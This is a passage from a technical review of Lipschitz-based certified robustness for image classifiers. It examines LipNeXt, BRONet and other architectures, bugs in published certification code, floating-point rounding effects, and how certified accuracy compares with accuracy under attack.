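| BRO layers | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
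| 2 million generated images | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |

ℓ2-norm pooling replaced a learned layer that shrinks the feature map before the dense layers. A linear layer with fewer outputs than inputs discards some directions, so it cannot preserve the length of every vector. ℓ2-norm pooling replaces each group of numbers with the length of the vector they form, so (3, 4) becomes 5. This preserves the overall length but loses the pattern within each group.

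In BRONet's ImageNet backbone, Lai and colleagues used norm regularization for the first six of the 14 convolutional layers and orthogonal BRO layers for the last eight.

Generated data was again the largest single contribution, at 3.1 points, but it helped less than on CIFAR-10, where BRONet-L gained 7.7. On CIFAR-10 the gain grew with the radius, to 12.0 points at 108/255, while on ImageNet it shrank to 2.0. A likely reason is that ImageNet networks overfit less, since they already have 1.28 million real images. Adding 2 million generated images makes the training set only about 2.6 times larger, while the 4 million that Lai and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 made it roughly 80 times larger.

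### Updating matrices without leaving the orthogonal set

LipNeXt reached 41.2% certified accuracy without generated data. It stores the orthogonal matrix itself and updates it only in ways that keep it orthogonal, instead of converting free parameters into an orthogonal matrix at every training step.

An ordinary gradient step would add a small matrix to the weights, and the sum would no longer be orthogonal. Hu and colleagues therefore start by removing the part of the gradient that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices. If X is the current matrix and G its gradient, the remaining part is

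G − X·(XᵀG + GᵀX)/2.

The optimizer turns this into a small matrix A with Aᵀ = −A, and the update is

X ← X·exp(A).

The result is orthogonal because exp(A)ᵀ·exp(A) = exp(−A)·exp(A) = I. In two dimensions, exp(A) is a rotation, and A determines its angle.

Computing a matrix exponential at every step would take too long. But large models need small learning rates, so A is usually small and the first few terms of the series approximate the exponential accurately. Hu and colleagues choose the number of terms based on A's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

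| Frobenius norm of A | Approximation of exp(A) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | I + A + A²/2 |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 |
| 0.25 to 1 | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + A⁴/24 |
| 1 or more | Exact exponential |

Like LipNeXt, SOC truncates the exponential series. SOC needs more terms because it applies the series to the whole parameter matrix, which is not small, while LipNeXt applies it only to the latest change.

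The truncated series is only approximately orthogonal. For a rotation by an angle θ, the first approximation in the table stretches every vector by a factor of √(1 + θ⁴/4). At a Frobenius norm of 0.05, θ is 0.035 and the stretch is about 0.00002%. If every update had an error this large, the matrix would stretch vectors by about 10% after 500,000 updates, the number in a 400-epoch run with batches of 1,024 images. A chain of 32 such matrices would stretch them about 23-fold, and certificates that assumed a Lipschitz constant of 1 would be badly wrong.

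Hu and colleagues use two techniques to keep training stable. At the end of each epoch, they replace X with the nearest orthogonal matrix. To find it, they compute the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and keep only UVᵀ, which sets every singular value to 1. In the example above, the stretch could then reach only about 0.02% before the next correction.

Hu and colleagues also adapt Lookahead, a method that steadies training by regularly moving the weights halfway back to their values K steps earlier. The midpoint of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal. For example, the midpoint of the identity and a 90-degree rotation shrinks every vector to 71% of its length. They instead add up the last K update matrices, return to the earlier weights and apply half the sum through the matrix exponential. In the example, this gives a 45-degree rotation.

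### Shifts in place of convolutions

Orthogonal matrices can mix the channels at one position, but the network also has to combine neighboring positions. LipNeXt does this by dividing the channels into five groups, shifting four of them by one position (one group in each direction) and leaving the fifth in place. Values that leave one edge of the feature map reappear at the opposite edge, so shifting only rearranges numbers and therefore preserves length. It has no parameters and needs no arithmetic.

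Hu and colleagues justify this choice with a theorem about convolutions that treat each channel separately and wrap around at the edges. According to the theorem, such a convolution preserves the length of every input only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. It can then only shift the channel and perhaps reverse its sign.

The one-dimensional case shows why. A convolution preserves the norm of every input only if its kernel has norm 1 and is perpendicular to each shifted copy of itself. A kernel with more than one non-zero entry fails the second condition. When a copy is shifted so that its first non-zero entry lines up with the original's last one, no other non-zero entries overlap, so the inner product is the product of two non-zero numbers. The same argument works in two dimensions.

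This argument requires the feature map to be at least 2k − 1 positions wide for a kernel of width k, since otherwise the copy can wrap around and overlap the original a second time. The published theorem omits this condition, and its proof has a gap because the last step uses only the facts that the squares of the kernel's entries add up to 1 and that the entries add up to 1 or −1. The kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) satisfies both conditions and preserves length on a ring of three positions, although it is not a shift. The gap does not affect LipNeXt's certificates, because a shift preserves length on a map of any size.

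If LipNeXt always shifted the same channels, the others would never move. Each block therefore mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix R, applies the shift S and then undoes the mixing with Rᵀ. The full block is

Z = σ(M·Rᵀ·S(R·(X + p)) + b),

where M is a second orthogonal matrix, b is a list of offsets, σ is the activation and p is a learned number for each position. Adding p does not affect the Lipschitz constant, because it adds the same amount to every image.

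The design runs without convolutions, as Hu and colleagues say, but mixing, shifting and unmixing are together mathematically equivalent to an orthogonal convolution with a cross-shaped kernel. BCOP builds its convolutions from similar steps, but LipNeXt fixes the number of shifted channels in advance and uses a simpler update for the matrices.

### The activation and the ablations

LipNeXt's activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. Its slope is always 1 or −1, so it preserves the length of both the signal and the gradient. Anil and colleagues' result against activations that act on one value at a time covers only those that never decrease, so it does not rule out β-Abs.

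With β = 0.5, β-Abs is equivalent to MinMax apart from a rotation. Rotating a pair (a, b) to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2), taking the absolute value of the first number and rotating back sorts the pair, with the larger number first. LipNeXt can learn these rotations because it has trainable orthogonal matrices before and after each activation.

After the last block, the network reduces each channel to a single number, its ℓ2 norm over all positions. This replaces both the neck and the large dense layers of CHORD LiResNet.

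Hu and colleagues tested these choices on CIFAR-10 with the 256-million-parameter network and no generated data. The full version uses β = 0.75 and shifts a quarter of the channels.

| Version | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| No correction after each epoch | 84.8 | 72.3 | 57.2 | 42.0 |
| No Lookahead | 84.4 | 72.4 | 57.8 | 42.7 |
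| No shifts | 62.2 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 32.2 |
| All channels shifted | 79.0 | 67.4 | 51.4 | 38.3 |
| No position numbers p | 84.3 | 72.1 | – | – |
| Zeros at the edges, with p | 84.6 | 72.6 | – | – |
| Zeros at the edges, without p | 84.5 | 72.4 | – | – |
| MinMax | 84.4 | 72.7 | 58.0 | 42.6 |
| β = 0.5 | 84.6 | 72.9 | 58.3 | 42.9 |
| β = 1 | 84.3 | 72.5 | 58.1 | 42.3 |

The shifts matter most. Removing them lowers certified accuracy at 36/255 by 19.6 points. Shifting every channel also lowers it, by 5.8 points, perhaps because the network then loses information about where features were in the image. Each of the other choices adds between 0.3 and 1.1 points.

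The better way to handle edges depends on whether the network has p, another source of information about position. Zero padding discards the values that leave the map, but it also marks where the edges are, and it does slightly better than wrapping around when the network lacks p. Once p is added, the network no longer needs the marks, and wrapping around does better because it preserves length.

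### Low-precision training

LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that modern graphics cards process much faster than the usual 32-bit format. Bfloat16 covers about the same range of magnitudes but keeps only two to three significant digits. It suits LipNeXt because the model's forward and backward passes consist mainly of shifts and multiplications by orthogonal matrices, which do not make vectors longer. This does not guarantee that a certificate remains valid after so much rounding.

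The earlier networks could not make full use of bfloat16. When Hu and colleagues trained LiResNet on ImageNet in this format, some values occasionally overflowed, so they had to use 32-bit numbers. BRONet computes Fourier transforms, which need complex numbers, and the main training frameworks do not support complex numbers at such low precision.

On a machine with eight H100 cards, an epoch took 8.9 minutes for the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for the 86-million-parameter BRONet. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt ran on two machines, and an epoch took the equivalent of 17.8 minutes on one. If it also trained for 400 epochs, training would take about five days on one machine.

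### Does a larger network certify more?

Hu and colleagues tested how certified accuracy depends on model size by training LipNeXt on a random subset of 400 ImageNet classes and certifying it at a radius of 1. The first table shows 32-layer networks, each with about twice as many parameters as the one above it.

| Width | Parameters (millions) | Clean | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 | 40.5 | 22.9 |
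| 1,456 | 128 | 43.5 | 24.5 |
| 2,048 | 256 | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| 2,896 | 512 | 48.5 | 28.2 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 51.7 | 30.0 |

Each doubling added between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of slowing. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, when LipNeXt was trained without generated data, certified accuracy fell once the model grew beyond 256 million parameters. This suggests that the small dataset, not the architecture, limited accuracy on CIFAR-10.

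The next table shows how depth affects certified accuracy, first at a fixed width and then at a fixed total of one billion parameters, where deeper networks are narrower.

| Layers | Width fixed at 2,048 | Parameters fixed at 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22.4 | 28.6 |
| 16 | 24.7 | 29.2 |
| 32 | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| 64 | 26.9 | 29.6 |
| 128 | 26.8 | 28.9 |

At a fixed width, certified accuracy stops rising at about 64 layers. However, the two figures in the last row should match, because both describe a 128-layer network of width 2,048, which has one billion parameters. Hu and colleagues report its certified accuracy as 26.8% in one experiment and 28.9% in the other, and its clean accuracy as 47.5% and 50.1%, without explaining the difference. If the higher figures are right, certified accuracy was still rising with depth at 128 layers. Either way, adding width is more effective than adding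 depth, since the 32-layer network with the same number of parameters reached 30.0%.

On all 1,000 classes at a radius of 1, the one-billion-parameter network certified 21.1% and the two-billion-parameter network 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet. Much of this lead probably comes from size. On 400 classes, the smallest LipNeXt, with 64 million parameters, had about three quarters of the certified accuracy of the one-billion-parameter version. If the same ratio holds for 1,000 classes, it would certify about 16%, only 2 points more than LiResNet. This estimate is rough because Hu and colleagues give no result for a small LipNeXt on the full dataset.

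### The effect of class count and ambiguous labels

The one-billion-parameter LipNeXt certified 30.0% of the test images with 400 classes but only 21.1% with 1,000. In an appendix to the LiResNet paper, Hu and colleagues studied the effect of the number of classes. They put the 1,000 classes in random order and trained a LiResNet on the first 100, the first 200 and so on, with a radius of 1. For comparison, they trained an ordinary version of the network on each subset, without a robustness requirement.

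Going from 100 classes to 1,000 lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by about 10 points, but it lowered the certified network's clean and certified accuracy by about 30 points each. Since LiResNet certifies 14.2% with 1,000 classes, it must have certified roughly 44% with 100.

The experiment shows the effect of the number of classes more clearly than a comparison between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt reaches certified accuracies of 73.2% and 44.1% at radius 36/255. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes but also a tenth as many training images per class. In the ImageNet subsets, every class keeps all its images, so a shortage of examples per class cannot explain the drop in certified accuracy.

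Hu and colleagues suggest the cause is that certificates require space between images with different labels. Each added class brings new boundaries, which makes it harder to keep all of them away from the images. A certificate must also hold against 999 rival classes on ImageNet, compared with nine on CIFAR-10.

Some ImageNet labels are also wrong or ambiguous. A certificate on a mislabeled image counts as a failure even if the network recognizes the object. Many photographs show several objects but have a single label, and certification requires the network to score that label well above the labels of the other objects. Hu and colleagues suggest other goals for these images, such as certifying that the correct class stays among the top few, or certifying a label for each part of the image.

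They do not measure how much these labels reduce accuracy. The ordinary network was trained on the same labels and lost only 10 points as classes were added, so label errors alone are unlikely to explain the certified network's loss of 30. Label errors may still harm certified training more than ordinary training, because certified training requires a margin on every image.

### Why transformers have not competed

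Transformers are the usual choice for very large models, but their central operation, attention, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues name it as the exception among standard neural network layers. An attention layer replaces the values at each position with a weighted average over all positions. The weights come from products of the values, so changing one value changes both the weights and the numbers being averaged.

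A small example shows why the sensitivity has no limit. Suppose three positions hold the numbers 0, a and −a, and each weight is proportional to e raised to the product of two positions' numbers. At the first position, all three weights are equal and the output is 0. If its number rises slightly above 0, the weight on a grows, and the output rises (1 + 2a²)/3 times as fast as the number does. That factor is 1 when a is 1, 67 when a is 10 and 6,667 when a is 100. Pixel values are bounded, so a finite bound exists for images, but it can be far too large to be useful.

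Transformers also use layer normalization, which divides the values by their standard deviation. When the standard deviation is close to zero, a tiny change in the input can cause a large change in the output.

Researchers have designed versions of attention with a finite Lipschitz constant, but the known bounds on it are loose. Hu and colleagues tested one version, OLSA, on CIFAR-10. It reached 56.6% certified accuracy at 36/255, compared with 62.6% for their transformer with fixed mixing of positions and 66.3% for a LiResNet of the same depth and width.

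Another version, L2 attention, bases its weights on distances between positions instead of products. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) explains that the Lipschitz bound of L2 attention depends on the size of the input, which makes a tight bound hard to obtain. The paper lists results for CertViT, a transformer with L2 attention that its designers first trained on ImageNet and then constrained. CertViT certified 33.1% of CIFAR-10 images and 2.3% of Tiny-ImageNet images, although its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.1%. The paper also describes LipsFormer, which has a finite Lipschitz constant and was trained on ImageNet, but whose designers reported no certified accuracy.

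LipShiFT, a network by Menon and colleagues, has the general layout of a vision transformer but no attention. It shifts some channels between positions, as LipNeXt does. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.2%, or 65.2% with generated data, compared with 78.1% for CHORD LiResNet. LipShiFT's figures may be too high, because its Lipschitz bound is reduced at test time to account for dropout. The reduction is valid only if the dropout layers shrink their outputs by the same factor at test time, which standard modern dropout does not do.

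LipNeXt's much better results with shifts suggest that certified networks may not need attention to classify images well. Hu and colleagues took the idea from research on ordinary image classifiers, where simple, parameter-free ways of mixing positions had replaced more complex ones with little loss of accuracy.

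## Do the published certificates hold?

The record certificates are probably sound for ordinary test images, but the formally verified checks published so far cover only small, fully connected networks. An error in the public code for SLL layers inflated benchmark figures. The other known flaws produced false certificates at the usual radii only on models or inputs that researchers had built to produce them.

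The certificate is a theorem about real numbers. As Brau and colleagues state it, it assumes a known Lipschitz constant and exact scores. A program computes the published accuracy, which can differ from what the theorem guarantees if the code does not match the formula, if it underestimates the Lipschitz constant, or if the computer rounds its results.

### The error in the SLL code

In an erratum dated 26 October 2023, Araujo and colleagues explained the error that Hu and colleagues had found in the public SLL code. An SLL layer divides by sums that contain ratios of trainable positive numbers, q_j/q_i. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 0.000001 to q_i. This made the sums slightly too small, so the layer subtracted too much from its input.

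The effect depends on q. In a layer with a single weight, the correct formula has slope −1 wherever the ReLU is on, while the code's version has slope −1 − 0.000002/q. If q is 1, the layer stretches distances by a harmless factor of 1.000002, but if training reduces q to 0.000001, the factor is 3.

Araujo and colleagues retrained their networks with a formula that needs no added constant. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after the correction, in percent.

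| Model | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLL Small | 62.6 → 62.8 | 53.8 → 53.7 | 45.3 → 45.2 | 20.4 → 19.4 |
| SLL Medium | 64.3 → 63.7 | 56.0 → 54.7 | 48.3 → 46.1 | 23.9 → 20.1 |
| SLL Large | 65.0 → 64.2 | 57.3 → 55.1 | 49.7 → 46.6 | 25.4 → 20.3 |
| SLL X-Large | 65.8 → 64.8 | 58.4 → 55.7 | 51.3 → 47.1 | 27.3 → 20.6 |

Training with the old formula and certifying with the correct one gave similar results. The larger networks lost more certified accuracy, perhaps because excess stretching multiplies from layer to layer. Much of the apparent benefit of size therefore came from the error. Going from the smallest model to the largest now adds 1.9 points at 108/255 instead of 6.0, and 2.0 points at 36/255 instead of 3.2.

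The original paper reported that SLL beat AOL at every radius on CIFAR-10, but after the correction SLL is ahead only at 36/255.

The main table of the corrected SLL paper still contains the old figures. Araujo and colleagues published no corrected figures for Tiny-ImageNet, and the LipNeXt paper lists the original ones. The error does not affect Hu and colleagues' comparison of dense layers for CHORD LiResNet, because they used a repaired SLL layer.

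Testing with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, did not reveal the error. SLL X-Large still classified 60.2% of the test images correctly at 108/255, well above the false certified accuracy of 51.3%, so the two figures looked consistent.

### Flaws in the GloRo code

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, described three flaws in the public GloRo code. One affected the calculation of Lipschitz constants in networks with very small weights. To exploit it, they took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer while doubling those in its last. These changes cancel out, so the network's decisions stayed the same, but the GloRo code computed tiny Lipschitz constants and reported 98.42% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial perturbations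 within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

Another flaw made the code certify, at any radius, inputs that received the same score for every class. Such inputs lie on a decision boundary, so their true radius is zero. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find them for their MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The remaining flaw was that rounding could reduce the computed Lipschitz constant of a network with extremely small weights to zero.

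An attacker could use these flaws to pass off a fragile model as a robust one, but they matter much less for normally trained models. Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier that calculates with exact fractions, using Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about the code. On three networks trained with GloRo, it gave certified accuracies only 0.01 points (MNIST), 0.03 points (Fashion MNIST) and 0.22 points (CIFAR-10) below those from the GloRo code.

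This result is reassuring about the GloRo method, but the networks were far simpler than the record holders. They were fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and the CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 35.95%.

### Estimating a norm from below

The GloRo code also estimates each layer's norm by power iteration, which cannot guarantee an upper bound. The estimate is ‖Mv‖/‖v‖, where M is the layer's matrix and v is the vector that repeated multiplication produces. The norm is the largest value of this ratio over all v, so the estimate is never too high and is usually slightly too low. An underestimated norm makes the certified radius too large.

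Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It replaces M with MᵀM, then applies the same step to the result, and so on. Each step squares the largest singular value. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the largest singular value. After k steps,

‖M‖ ≤ ‖M_k‖_F^(1/2ᵏ),

where M_k is the current matrix and ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm. Repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the others, so the bound quickly becomes tight.

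The table compares the two methods on a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.9, whose true norm is 1. Power iteration starts from a vector with equal components in the two singular directions.

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.951 | 1.345 |
| 1 | 0.962 | 1.134 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 1.011 |
| 5 | 0.990 | 1.00002 |

An error of about 1% per layer compounds across a network. If a network had 20 such layers and power iteration stopped after five steps, the product of the estimates would be 19% too low and every certified radius 23% too large.

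*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) proved that Gram iteration gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant at every step. In the paper's test, Gram iteration converged in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. Each Gram step takes more computation because it multiplies whole matrices instead of a matrix and a vector, but a certificate needs the calculation only once, after training.

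Of the recent record holders, LiResNet depends most on power iteration, which it uses to bound its backbone. CHORD LiResNet uses it for the convolutions but has orthogonal dense layers, and BRONet uses it only for its first, unconstrained layers. LipNeXt's matrices are orthogonal, so it does not use power iteration. AOL and SLL use formulas that give a true upper bound if the code implements them correctly.

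The effect of an estimation error depends on how steeply certified accuracy falls as the radius grows. With generated data, CHORD LiResNet loses about 10 points for each 36/255 added to the radius, so near 36/255, an overall Lipschitz bound that is 1% too low would inflate certified accuracy by only about 0.1 points. A 2% error would be enough to produce BRONet's 0.2-point lead over CHORD LiResNet, but not the larger improvements in the record.

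### Rounding inside the network

Tobler and colleagues' certifier rules out rounding errors in its own calculations, but its proof assumes that the network computes exactly. Real networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Rounding can make a network's output jump between two almost identical inputs, so the network as it runs on a computer is not a Lipschitz function.

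In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) showed that the slack in Lipschitz bounds does not always absorb these jumps. He searched near the decision boundaries of Tobler and colleagues' three networks and found false certificates for all of them. In 32-bit arithmetic, their radii were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, at least 70,000 times smaller than 36/255. In 16-bit arithmetic (float16), they were between about 0.0004 and 0.009.

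Murray also attacked every certified test image at the usual radius for its dataset, using 32-bit arithmetic and only pixel values that an ordinary image file can store. He found no false certificates on the three normally trained networks. An attack cannot prove that none exist, but most images had margins much larger than the rounding errors.

He then altered the networks to make rounding matter. In the MNIST network, he added one million to every value in the last hidden layer and chose the output layer's offsets to cancel the addition. In exact arithmetic, this barely changes the network and leaves its Lipschitz bound the same. But neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so the hidden values lose their finer detail before the output layer cancels the addition.

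The altered network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3. Murray found that 24 of these certificates were false. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of the certified images. His search could miss some, so the true numbers may be higher.

### A certificate that allows for rounding

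Murray's solution is to require a larger margin. His condition is

margin − K·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where K bounds how fast the gap between two classes can change. E₁ limits the effect of rounding on that gap at the image itself, and E₂ limits it at every other input within the radius. For example, a 1-Lipschitz network with a margin of 0.30 has 0.10 to spare at 36/255, so its certificate survives if E₁ and E₂ add up to less than 0.10.

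The proof also assumes that K is a true upper bound, that every calculation stays within the range of the number format, and that the activation introduces no rounding of its own. ReLU and the absolute value meet the last condition. Murray checked the proof with Rocq, a program for verifying mathematics, but his certifier is an unverified Python program.

To calculate E₁ and E₂, Murray tracks the worst possible rounding error through the network. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most its norm and adds new error, which grows with the number of inputs per neuron and the size of the values. The next table shows how accounting for this error reduces certified accuracy, in percent. For the last column, Murray tightens the limits by also running each network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the difference.

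| Dataset | Radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding covered | Covered, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The large drop on CIFAR-10 comes from a worst-case calculation that assumes all rounding errors add up in the most harmful way, so it does not mean that half of the certificates were false. The drop is largest on CIFAR-10 because rounding errors grow with the length of the image vector, which is about 29 for these images, roughly 200 times the perturbation radius.

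Murray's method certified the same images as when he ignored rounding for networks running in 64-bit arithmetic, but it certified none for networks running in float16. The method is practical for small networks, since bounding the norms of the CIFAR-10 network took 19.5 seconds with a 64-bit version of Gram iteration, compared with tens of hours with exact fractions.

### What this means for LipNeXt

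LipNeXt is trained in bfloat16, which is less precise than float16. This does not by itself invalidate its certificates, because a certificate depends on the final weights and the arithmetic used at inference. Hu and colleagues restore exact orthogonality at the end of each epoch, so errors accumulated during training should be negligible in the final matrices.

Running the finished network in bfloat16 would be riskier. Rounding to this format changes each entry of an orthogonal matrix by up to 0.4%, so the matrix is no longer exactly orthogonal. If the errors behave like random noise, they raise its largest singular value by about 0.2%. The 32-block CIFAR-10 network multiplies by three such matrices per block, so in the worst case its Lipschitz constant could reach about 1.25 instead of 1. For the 256-million-parameter model trained without generated data, that would lower certified accuracy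 at 36/255 from 73.2% to about 70%, below BRONet's 70.6%. The real effect is probably much smaller, because the matrices are unlikely to all stretch the same direction.

Rounding during the calculation would add to this. Murray found false certificates in float16 at radii up to 0.009. Bfloat16 is eight times coarser, so if the radii grow in proportion, they could reach about 0.07, half of 36/255. Graphics cards usually add up 16-bit products in 32-bit precision, which reduces the error, but Murray's theory does not yet cover this arithmetic. It does not cover residual connections either, so it cannot be applied directly to networks that compute them as separate additions.

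In 32-bit arithmetic, actual rounding errors are probably far too small to affect the record, as they were in Murray's normally trained networks. Proving this would be harder, because by a rough calculation with his formulas, the worst-case error for the same LipNeXt model is on the order of 10, while a certificate at 36/255 requires a margin of only 0.2. In 64-bit arithmetic, the worst-case error falls below 0.0000001. Measuring the singular values of the trained matrices and rerunning the 10,000 test images in 64-bit arithmetic would therefore settle most of the remaining doubt about the CIFAR-10 record without new training.

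## How far is certified accuracy from empirical robustness, and why?

On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of two recent Lipschitz models is 4 to 6 percentage points below their accuracy under attack at radius 36/255, and 16 to 22 points below it at 108/255. The gap to the best adversarially trained models is wider. At radius 0.5, such a model keeps about 85% accuracy under attack, while a Lipschitz model trained for that radius certifies 52%. Roughly half of this shortfall seems to come from certificates that understate the Lipschitz model's robustness, and the other half from the model being less robust than the adversarially trained one. Randomized smoothing also certifies more images than Lipschitz models do, especially on ImageNet.

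### The gap within one model

An image is undecided if no certificate proves it robust and no attack proves it vulnerable. For CHORD LiResNet at 108/255, certificates cover 5,350 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The network misclassifies another 3,040, either unperturbed or under attack, and the remaining 1,610 are undecided. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between 53.5% and 69.6%.

The table gives both limits for CHORD LiResNet (Hu and colleagues) and BRONet-M (Lai and colleagues). Both teams used AutoAttack, but only CHORD LiResNet was trained with generated data. The last column gives the radius, estimated by linear interpolation, at which certified accuracy equals the accuracy under attack.

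| Model | Radius | Under attack | Certified | Difference | Radius certified for the same share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHORD LiResNet | 36/255 | 82.3 | 78.1 | 4.2 | 19/255 |
| CHORD LiResNet | 72/255 | 76.4 | 66.6 | 9.8 | 41/255 |
| CHORD LiResNet | 108/255 | 69.6 | 53.5 | 16.1 | 63/255 |
| BRONet-M | 36/255 | 76.1 | 69.9 | 6.2 | 16/255 |
| BRONet-M | 72/255 | 69.7 | 55.3 | 14.4 | 36/255 |
| BRONet-M | 108/255 | 62.6 | 40.4 | 22.2 | 54/255 |

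The difference grows with the radius, but the ratio between the two radii stays between 1.7 and 1.9 for CHORD LiResNet and between 2.0 and 2.2 for BRONet-M. The certificates seem to understate every radius by a factor of about two. That factor is an upper estimate, since a stronger attack would lower the figures in the third column.

It is hard to say how much lower. AutoAttack combines four attacks, some of which use the network's gradients. The software guide to *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust models, shows why one attack is not enough. On 50 CIFAR-10 images, an adversarially trained network kept 58% accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps that increase the loss. Adding the first part of AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 54%, and adding the second lowered it to 52%.

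AutoAttack is most reliable on networks that give it useful gradients. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) accepts only models with non-zero gradients, no randomness and no optimization loop at test time, because defenses that break these rules often make the attack's search harder without making the model more robust. Lipschitz networks generally meet all three conditions, so their true robust accuracy is probably closer to their AutoAttack accuracy than to their certified accuracy, though nobody has proved this.

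The pattern is similar on harder datasets. At 108/255, the difference between CHORD LiResNet's certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack is 13.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 15.1 points on Tiny-ImageNet (18.6% certified, 33.7% under attack). Neither paper's attack results include ImageNet, and the tables in the LipNeXt paper list only clean and certified accuracy.

Hu and colleagues also reported that CHORD LiResNet's certified accuracy was higher than the accuracy of earlier Lipschitz models under attack. On CIFAR-10, this is true at 36/255, where CPL XL and SLL X-Large had 71.3% and 70.3% accuracy under attack, and narrowly true at 72/255. It is not true at 108/255, where SLL X-Large had 60.2% accuracy under attack, 6.7 points higher than CHORD LiResNet's certified accuracy.

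### The gap to adversarially trained models

Researchers usually test ℓ2 robustness on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 (about 128/255). In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues reported about 95.5% clean accuracy and about 85% accuracy under AutoAttack at that radius. Later models may have done better, so the comparison below could understate the gap.

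The CHORD LiResNet model that Hu and colleagues trained for a radius of 0.5 certifies 52.2% of the test images and has 74.3% clean accuracy. It trails the adversarially trained model by about 33 points in robust accuracy and 21 points in clean accuracy.

The main CHORD LiResNet model, with 87.0% clean accuracy, helps split the gap in two. Extrapolating its results slightly, from 108/255 to a radius of 0.5, gives about 46% certified accuracy and about 66% accuracy under attack. This difference of about 20 points accounts for roughly half of the 39-point gap between 46% and 85%. The other 19 points are the difference between this model and the 85% network under the same attack, so the model would remain well behind even if its certificates were perfect.

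Part of those 19 points is ordinary classification error, because the clean accuracies differ by 8.5 points. The rest is weaker robustness, since the attack lowers the accuracy of the adversarially trained model by about 11 points and that of CHORD LiResNet by about 21.

#### Why ℓ∞ results are not comparable

The best-known robustness figures for CIFAR-10 use the ℓ∞ norm instead of ℓ2, limiting how far each color value can move. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) reports 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255 per value. Because the norms differ, LipNeXt's 81.7% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 does not show that certified models have overtaken adversarial training.

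BRONet-L certifies 70.6% of the test images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, but its accuracy fell to 21.0% when Lai and colleagues attacked it with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The ℓ∞ limit allows much larger perturbations overall. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about 12 times 36/255. The ℓ2 limit does allow some perturbations that the ℓ∞ limit forbids, such as changing a single value by 36/255.

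#### A predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked how far more computation could raise ℓ∞ robustness. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality, then fitted formulas such as

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. As N and D grow, the first two terms vanish and only E remains. B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. Even with perfect generated images, the fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off at around 90%.

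Reaching human performance, also about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 graphics cards, and up to a billion times the computation used for the 73.71% model. The estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates so far, and it assumes the architectures and training methods of 2024.

Part of the ceiling may be due to the test images rather than the networks. Three members of Bartoldson's team looked at the 2,629 adversarial images that their best model got wrong. Assuming that people would recognize all the other images, average human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attack had either removed any recognizable trace of the labeled object or produced a convincing picture of something else. Excluding those 727 images raises the model's accuracy to 79.49%.

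This ceiling probably does not apply to the usual certified radii. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.5 is less than a third as long as the largest the ℓ∞ limit allows, so it should spoil fewer images. The 85% result at that radius is close to 90%, and nothing suggests it is a limit. But the study tested only ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and involved three people, so it does not settle the question for ℓ2.

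#### ImageNet

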